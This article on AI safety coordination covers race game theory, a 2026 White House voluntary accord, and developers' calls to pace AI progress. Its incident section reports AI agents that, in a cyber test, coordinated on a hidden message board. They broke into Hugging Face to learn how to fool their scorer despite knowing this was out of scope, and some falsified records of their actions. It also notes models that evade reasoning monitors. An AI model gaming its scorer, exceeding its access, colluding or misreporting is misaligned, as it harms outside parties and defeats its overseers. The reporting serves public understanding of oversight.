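# Safety coordination among AI developers and governments, and the case for mandatory guardrails

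## Why rival AI developers find it hard to slow down alone

Safety coordination in artificial intelligence (AI) means that rival developers, with or without the help of governments, adopt common precautions so that none gains by skipping them. It can range from sharing information about accidents to a joint halt. Some supporters think voluntary commitments are enough, meaning published promises that no law directly enforces. Others want mandatory guardrails, which are legal duties on developers that aim to prevent severe harm and are backed by penalties or by a power to stop the developers. Most of these proposals rest on a claim that the companies themselves make, that competition pushes each of them to move faster than is safe and that none can slow down alone.

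Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The American ones include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI, and they compete with each other and with developers in China.

AI safety involves two different concerns. One is misuse, where a model complies with a user's request for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other is a failure of alignment, which is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model by rewarding results that score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, so the model can learn to score well in a way nobody wanted. If such a model is capable enough, people may lose control of it.

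Both worries grow as progress speeds up, and AI now contributes to that speed. In recursive self-improvement, AI models are used to build more capable successors; the process is called "full" when no human takes part. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

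### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was an incident at OpenAI, a competitor. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an AI agent (a model that does long pieces of computer work by itself) has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

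Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

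No human told the agents to do this. An oversight in the test had given many of them impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that scorer worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task but produced information for the rest. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside what they had been asked to do, yet more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board when it began joined in. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some record of their own actions, always on a small scale. None of these efforts could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

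OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know what those signs meant. A security alert on July 19 led to the discovery, and OpenAI disclosed its role two days later. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

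OpenAI then locked away the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New rules require monitoring the written reasoning of models of a certain capability during training or tests with access to tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

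The numbers of agents and messages come from logs and seem fairly reliable, but the explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain because it depends more on AI summaries. The volume of material forced the investigators to hand much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose agents had joined in the hacking. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that the investigators noticed no lying in the model's analysis but doubted that they would have caught it. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which left out both the earlier episodes in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticized this restriction.

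The direct harm was small. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months, though this forecast may be wrong. Even developers who take it seriously may find it hard to stay slow alone. OpenAI paused in August after a public break-in, and reported significant cost and delay to its research. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, holds that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down by itself.

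### The race as a game

Suppose two companies are playing a game in which each chooses between developing AI carefully and developing it fast. The payoffs below are made up for illustration. Each cell lists Company A's payoff first, then Company B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | Company B is careful | Company B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

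Developer A does better by racing, whatever developer B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they could have had by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither developer is malicious or reckless.

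Would it help if the companies trusted each other more? With these payoffs, no. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general test, which is to compare expected payoffs. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will be careful:

- Being careful is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.
- Going fast is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*.

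Going fast wins by exactly 1 whatever *p* is. Even complete confidence in B leaves A better off racing.

Unlike trust, a penalty can make both companies choose to be careful. If the expected penalty for going fast is above 1, racing has no advantage at any value of *p*. The expected penalty is its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A fine of 5 that regulators impose one time in ten costs a company 0.5 on average, so both still race. If regulators catch one offender in four, the same fine costs 1.25 on average, and neither races. The companies then pay no fines and get 3 each instead of 2, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for a law that binds it. The penalty has to apply to both companies. If it applies only to A, then A slows down and gets 1 while B races and gets 4.

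All of this assumes that racing alone is a company's best outcome, which may not be true. If one company's haste causes a disaster that hurts both, racing alone is worth less than 4, and once its value drops below 3, the best replies change. At 2.5, for example, A's best reply to a careful rival is to be careful, but its best reply to a fast rival is still to go fast. Both companies being careful is then a stable outcome, and so is both going fast. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. A's choice now depends on how confident it is that B will be careful. By the same test as before, A should be careful if it thinks the chance of that is above two in three. If racing alone is worth only 1.5, a chance above 40 percent is enough.

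*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, make the race to build it a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats loss of control as harming both the developer and its rival, and assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for those who race. Both works are about countries, and the argument is somewhat weaker for companies. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may give too little weight to the worst accidents because it can't pay out more than it owns.

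Profit-seeking companies can nevertheless have reason to hold back if the danger is large enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about their own profits and can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster becomes possible, and it would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm gains by departing from). When the risk is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, similar to the trust dilemma. When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium.

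Whether developers race depends heavily on how dangerous they believe the technology is, and they disagree about this. Suppose developer A thinks racing alone is worth 2.5, while developer B, which is less worried, thinks it is worth 4. B will race. A can predict this, and its best response is to race too, so one unworried competitor is enough to make a more cautious developer abandon its restraint.

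### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, derive five conditions that favor cooperation, each corresponding to a value in the game. High trust means a higher *p*. Shared upside raises the 3 that each company gets when both are careful, and low exposure raises the 1 that a careful company gets when its rival races. Low advantage lowers the 4 that a company gets by racing alone, and shared downside lowers the 2 that each gets when both race. Fines and legal liability work mainly by lowering the 4 and the 2.

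The same reasoning explains why drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain a lot from reaching the market first. Regulation, liability and customers already make them bear much of the cost of an unsafe product. The paper argues that AI companies bore less of that cost in 2019. It suggests correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks, doing joint research on shared safety problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding or punishing companies according to the standards they keep.

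The paper acknowledges limits to its argument. The problem shrinks if being first brings little advantage, as happens in some industries. Companies can also choose degrees of caution between "careful" and "fast", and a company may be unable to tell whether its rival is keeping to an agreement. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a broken promise next time, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. But Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress makes the race more like a single round, because there may be no next time that matters. If recursive self-improvement is speeding up progress as much as Amodei believes, it is also weakening one of the better reasons to expect companies to cooperate unprompted.

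### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Real AI races have more than two entrants, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models one with *n* teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works properly with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

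If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity, *e*, among the five teams lowers it to 60 percent.

In the model, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If the two teams in the same example learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent. When every team knows every other team's capability, a leader with a close rival has good reason to cut corners on safety. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but lowers it when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks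 with safety in that situation, and when there are many teams, the winner is seldom weak.

Secrecy can undermine an agreement to slow down, because companies need to see enough of each other's progress to know whether the others are complying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and respond. A firm that can hide its internal progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and so gains more by breaking a mutual slowdown. *Racing to the Precipice* has each team choose its safety level once, with no chance to react to the others, so Fudenberg and Koh's model looks like the closer fit for companies trying to keep an agreement. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information can raise or lower the risk in races between states, which compete less when they discover they are far apart.

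*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it takes 69 months, and the chance is about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs taken from a published scenario, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and should not be read as predictions. The more useful finding is that when one lab adopts the slower pace by itself, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that the same rule would bring if it bound everyone.

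A little evidence comes from experiments with people as well as from mathematical models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had participants play a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player a step and a half and paid more immediately, but added to the risk of a setback at the end. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, although the experimenters had expected them to. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one and, less reliably, if they were falling behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and the players were not running companies. Even so, the patterns fit the simple theoretical game fairly well, since the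 main reason to go fast in that game is that the other side might.

### Forms that coordination can take

Proposals for getting out of this situation vary in weight. The table runs from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Form | What companies must do | What governments must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Tell each other, and perhaps officials, about incidents, dangerous capabilities and safety methods | Very little, beyond making clear what competitors may lawfully discuss |
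| Common tests | Agree on tests, run them on every new model and report results in a comparable form | Nothing strictly, though a public body could design or run the tests |
| Outside inspection | Give assessors access to models, records and staff | Nothing for willing companies; pass a law to reach unwilling ones |
| Joint limits | Accept a ceiling on capability or on the pace of progress, and let others check it | Permit the agreement, and probably enforce it |
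| A halt | Stop training more capable models until agreed conditions hold | Order and police the halt at home, and reach agreement with other governments |

Information sharing and common tests work mostly by building trust. That may be enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma they change little by themselves, because a company still gains by racing even when it knows its rival is careful. Joint safety research helps somewhat more, since it makes precautions easier for everyone who takes part.

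Outside inspection makes promises and penalties more effective because it raises the chance that someone notices a breach. Amodei wants every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others. Such access would go well beyond six days of inspection at OpenAI within a scope that OpenAI had set. After the Hugging Face incident, METR asked that investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reported.

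Joint limits directly target the advantage of racing. They also need government involvement sooner than lighter forms of coordination do, because an agreement among competitors to slow down may violate antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some versions will require government support. Extending a limit to developers in other countries, including authoritarian ones, requires diplomacy and a way to verify compliance.

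A halt is the most demanding option for everyone, and it still leaves some danger in place. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, existing systems can still pose a risk during a halt, and that risk falls only as safety research catches up with them.

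## The case for letting companies police themselves

The US government has so far kept to the lightest of these forms. President Donald Trump wants AI companies to police themselves, and on September 29, 2026, he and the leaders of six companies signed a short voluntary agreement to that effect. His adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar", has explained much of the reasoning.

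When Amodei called for pacing and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, Sacks told them to go ahead. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his reply. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He objected to what he thought they wanted in return: an exemption from antitrust law, an approval process for new models, and outside evaluators to police competitors who are not at the frontier. He suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their own position.

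Sacks argues that companies have reason to be careful even if no regulator makes them, because carelessness is expensive. In his view, customers avoid models that behave unpredictably, and a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack can expect enormous claims for damages. After the Hugging Face breach, he argued, giving up some raw power for reliability was good business. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar point at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes him as saying that "safety is how trust is earned."

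A second argument is that developers understand their systems better than officials do, and that a detailed technical rule can be out of date soon after it takes effect. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* makes both points, and they seem right as far as they go. Legislators writing a few years ago would probably not have anticipated 1,200 agents organizing themselves through a message board. But developers can know more than regulators and still miss serious risks, as OpenAI did when it missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Defenders of the argument also sometimes take it too far. It supports letting companies choose their precautions, but it does not obviously support letting them decide whether to take any. National Law Review suggests that a law could require effective controls and independent testing while leaving the technical details to companies and evaluators.

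Supporters of self-policing also tend to think the danger is smaller than Amodei does. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he is right, a failure of self-policing would do less harm, and binding rules would be harder to justify, particularly if they slowed American companies in their competition with China. Some of the enthusiasm is financial. Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes founders and investors at a San Francisco event who expected the hands-off approach to raise profits at companies selling AI-powered defense and security systems.

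### What existing law can do

Companies that police themselves are still subject to law. Trump told reporters that alongside self-regulation "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI," according to Associated Press' *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (2026). Sacks puts more emphasis on product liability, the law that lets people claim damages for harm from a defective product.

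Liability has the advantage that nobody has to predict which precautions a future model will need, because a court looks at what went wrong after the event. It also lets the company, which knows most about the system, decide how to avoid the harm. And every company that sells in the same market faces the threat of a lawsuit, so liability does not put one cautious developer at a disadvantage to its faster rivals.

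In the game from the previous section, going fast was worth 1 more than being careful, whatever the rival did. Suppose going fast also brings a one in ten chance of an accident that does 20 worth of damage to other people, while a careful company has no accidents. If courts always made the company pay in full, going fast would cost it 2 on average, and it would choose to be careful. But if victims can prove their case only half the time and the company has only 8 to pay them with, the expected cost falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × 8, or 0.4, and the company goes fast.

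Liability works best for harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace. It is least useful for the disasters that most worry Amodei, because the damage could exceed the company's assets and compensation might come too late to matter. A near miss that injures nobody may not lead to a lawsuit, even if it reveals a serious fault.

The Hugging Face breach also fits awkwardly under product liability because the agents were running in an internal test and no customer had bought the model that drove most of the attack. A victim of such an accident might have to show that the developer was negligent instead of claiming for a defective product.

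Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that from December 9, 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person then has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Constantin presents this as the same choice Sacks favors. The comparison is only partly apt, since the EU also regulates AI models directly, and its liability directive compensates individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

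Criminal law helps more with misuse than with alignment failures. Prosecutors can charge a person who uses a model to hack a bank. But the main federal hacking statute is aimed at people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission, and no human told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The agreement of September 29 is the fullest official statement of what self-policing should involve. "Super intelligence" in its title is Trump's preferred name for AI and does not mean AI far beyond human ability. Trump signed it with four chief executives, Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang of Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. According to Hindustan Times, others attended the meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's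 founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company then commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
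2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent body makes its own assessment of whether the controls and monitoring work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

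The clause about hacking reflects recent events. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorization during evaluations, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and add that they are committed to the measures whether or not a law requires them.

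The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. National Law Review points out that it does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Business Standard adds that there is no common auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor, agree on a narrow set of questions, and keep the answers private without breaking the Accord. A board committee that learns of a serious problem has no specified duty to delay a release.

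The missing definition of independence matters because an audit will reassure fewer people if the supporters of self-policing and the developers disagree about which evaluators to trust. Sacks has questioned whether METR is independent, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, observes that the companies that signed the Accord already followed several of its practices, and that existing safeguards had not always worked. Basu reports that Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the document only "a start".

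The administration has since added deadlines. On December 3, 2026, members of its AI task force met company representatives, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the resulting commitments. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, although a company that misses one still faces no penalty.

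### Voluntary government review before release

A separate arrangement lets the government examine some models early, if their developers agree. Trump had planned to sign an order creating it on May 21, 2026, but the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it began, while some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, reportedly concerned that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American development and let China take the lead (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

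The draft explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement, so Sacks was objecting to what it might lead to. His concern is plausible. If most large developers submit their models, customers and officials may start to distrust any model that has skipped the review, and a developer may in practice have to submit even though it is legally free to refuse. The draft also allowed the government up to 90 days of early access. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that this would be a real drawback in a fast race, but they think the security benefits justify it. They also argue that if the order were canceled, officials would still seek access to models, but privately and on terms that varied from case to case.

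Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The main change that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, identifies was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The full text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process:

- Agencies develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
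- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that description.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order again rules out mandatory licensing, and it gives officials no power to stop a release, whatever they find. It is also narrower than the Accord. The classified test measures cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

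The order drew criticism from opposite directions. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who thought it did almost nothing to protect Americans, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called its voluntary nature a "fiction" and feared that officials would use it to extend their control.

The government then kept the resulting framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than two dozen other organizations objected in a letter to Trump on September 9. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress, on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, on the right, and included the R Street Institute. They accepted that national security might justify withholding parts of the framework, but wanted its standards, requirements and structure to be public. They also warned that sharing it only with the largest companies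 could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Secrecy also weakens the case for self-policing, because customers can't reward a company for passing a review if they don't know what the review involved.

### What developers already do together

The companies were cooperating before the White House became involved. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on the safety of advanced models, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Leaders or founders of two members, Microsoft and Amazon, attended the September meeting but did not sign the Accord.

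In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models or safeguards, threats from people trying to exploit them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company discovers a way of tricking models into giving dangerous help, the same trick may well work on its rivals' models, and a warning lets those companies fix the problem before many people know about it. Each company gains from such warnings, so sharing them does not require much sacrifice. But the Forum cannot fine a member or block a release.

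OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on models the other had released. To allow this, both relaxed some of the outer safeguards on their models. They published their findings in August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that two of them, o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, were about as well aligned as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying because they were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. All the models tested from both companies, except o3, showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

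OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they did well at following a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. They were less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. The OpenAI models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

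The exercise is good evidence that competitors can inspect each other's work and publish unflattering results without a law requiring it, but weaker evidence that they would do so when more was at stake. The models were already on the market, so neither company risked a delayed launch. The companies also used different tests, which makes it hard to say whose models were safer overall. Neither had to act on the findings or repeat the exercise.

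### If one company withdraws

The main objection to all these arrangements is that they protect people only while every important company takes part. Suppose five developers spend an extra month testing each new model and a sixth stops. The sixth can now release sooner and win customers from the others, who have to decide whether to continue the extra testing. Its models can also cause the accident that the others are trying to prevent. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior safety role at OpenAI, told the Los Angeles Times that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and gave companies a lot of freedom. He noted that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart, which leaves little time to persuade a company that has stopped to rejoin.

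If, as Sacks says, only two companies are at the frontier, a promise between them would cover most of the danger, and what the others do wouldn't matter much. But two companies are enough for a prisoner's dilemma, so each could still have a reason to break the promise. The argument also depends on no other company catching up.

A better reply is that withdrawing would hurt the company. Dismissing its auditor would alarm customers and give future plaintiffs evidence against it, and might provoke Congress into passing the law that the Accord mentions as a possibility. OpenAI's behavior in 2026 offers some support. Without any legal requirement, it paused training after the Hugging Face breach and, according to the Associated Press, halted the rollout of a new model the day before the White House meeting. But the pause came after an embarrassing public failure, when the pressure to be careful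 was unusually strong. How companies treated their earlier promises in calmer periods is probably a better guide.

The reply also leaves unclear what the Accord adds. Companies would be careful without it if customers and courts already make carelessness unprofitable, and if they don't, the Accord has no penalty of its own to deter carelessness. It could do the most good in a trust dilemma, where each company would be careful if it were confident that its rivals were too. Outside audits could provide that confidence, but only if the companies let each other see the results, which the Accord does not require.

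## The case for developers slowing down together

An audit can show that a company's precautions are failing, but it does not give the company time to fix them while its rivals keep developing AI. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies want governments to prepare for that situation. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

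### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The statement's signers ask only that the US government back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," including technical tools and methods of governance. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they are not yet asking any company to slow down. The signers worry that AI companies may be close to automating AI research. If progress then becomes too fast to control, nobody will have a way to slow all the developers at once.

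The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list into *Pacing the Frontier* that day, when it had 1,134 signers. Almost half (533) worked at Anthropic, with 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

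The signers were still a small minority of the staff. A tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about the AI industry, puts them at about 10 percent of Anthropic, 3 percent of OpenAI and 2 percent of Google DeepMind, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

The seventy signers who left comments disagree about a lot. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous, but wants the option to slow down in case it becomes so. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvise in a crisis.

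They also disagree about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic considers the risks too serious to leave to voluntary commitments and wants binding oversight now. Luke Drago, also at Thinking Machines, fears that many slowdown proposals would put control of AI into a few hands.

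The statement is good evidence that many people close to the technology want to be able to slow it down, but much weaker evidence that they want to do it now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the wording was far too soft. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares compares AI to a bridge whose engineers disagree about whether its chance of collapsing is small or large. He says someone would close that bridge, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but thinks a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

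### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei went beyond the statement and asked for an actual slowdown. His essay proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer accepts them, as Anthropic already has, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
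3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The steps can overlap, but the second and third depend heavily on the first for verification. The Indian Express article *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes how the second might work. A model would have to pass a series of checkpoints, each requiring evidence of alignment to match the model's capabilities. Developers could also limit what goes into developing a model, such as the computing power used for training or the use of AI to improve AI.

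The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that, for the third step, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Governments could next agree to test models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder, and a limit on the overall pace of AI development, or a pause, would be hardest.

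Because legislation is slow, he thinks companies should set standards together without waiting for it, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had already asked for something similar in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

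Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. He added that OpenAI could start on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. This partly answers Sacks, who had told the two companies to go ahead without either. Musk also backed the call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details "need working through" but the direction was right. None of these replies committed a company to a particular speed, so they show more agreement about the problem than about what each company would give up.

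### What OpenAI proposes

In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted Anthropic's wish for an option to pause with OpenAI's view that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist was asking companies to slow down before those rules existed.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared "safety bars", standards a developer must meet before continuing. He wants these bars to be widely mandatory, and suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

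Part of Pachocki's concern is that monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down. He thinks the strongest argument against slowing down is that people will need smarter models to defend themselves against dangerous ones. He accepts this as a reason to keep building, but not as an excuse for recklessness.

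On November 30, OpenAI published a post in which Altman and Brockman set out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. To measure capability, they favor perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

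A developer with excellent safeguards might satisfy the second principle but still fail the first because its model was too far beyond human ability. Altman and Brockman want both principles because they think people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond their understanding.

The post says much less about enforcement. It does not specify who would set the limits, who would judge whether safeguards were sufficient, or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway. It leaves "society" to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but does not propose how. Pachocki's essay did name some possible enforcers.

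Without an enforcer, the principles have the same weakness as the Accord. A visible shared standard could still help with one problem. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

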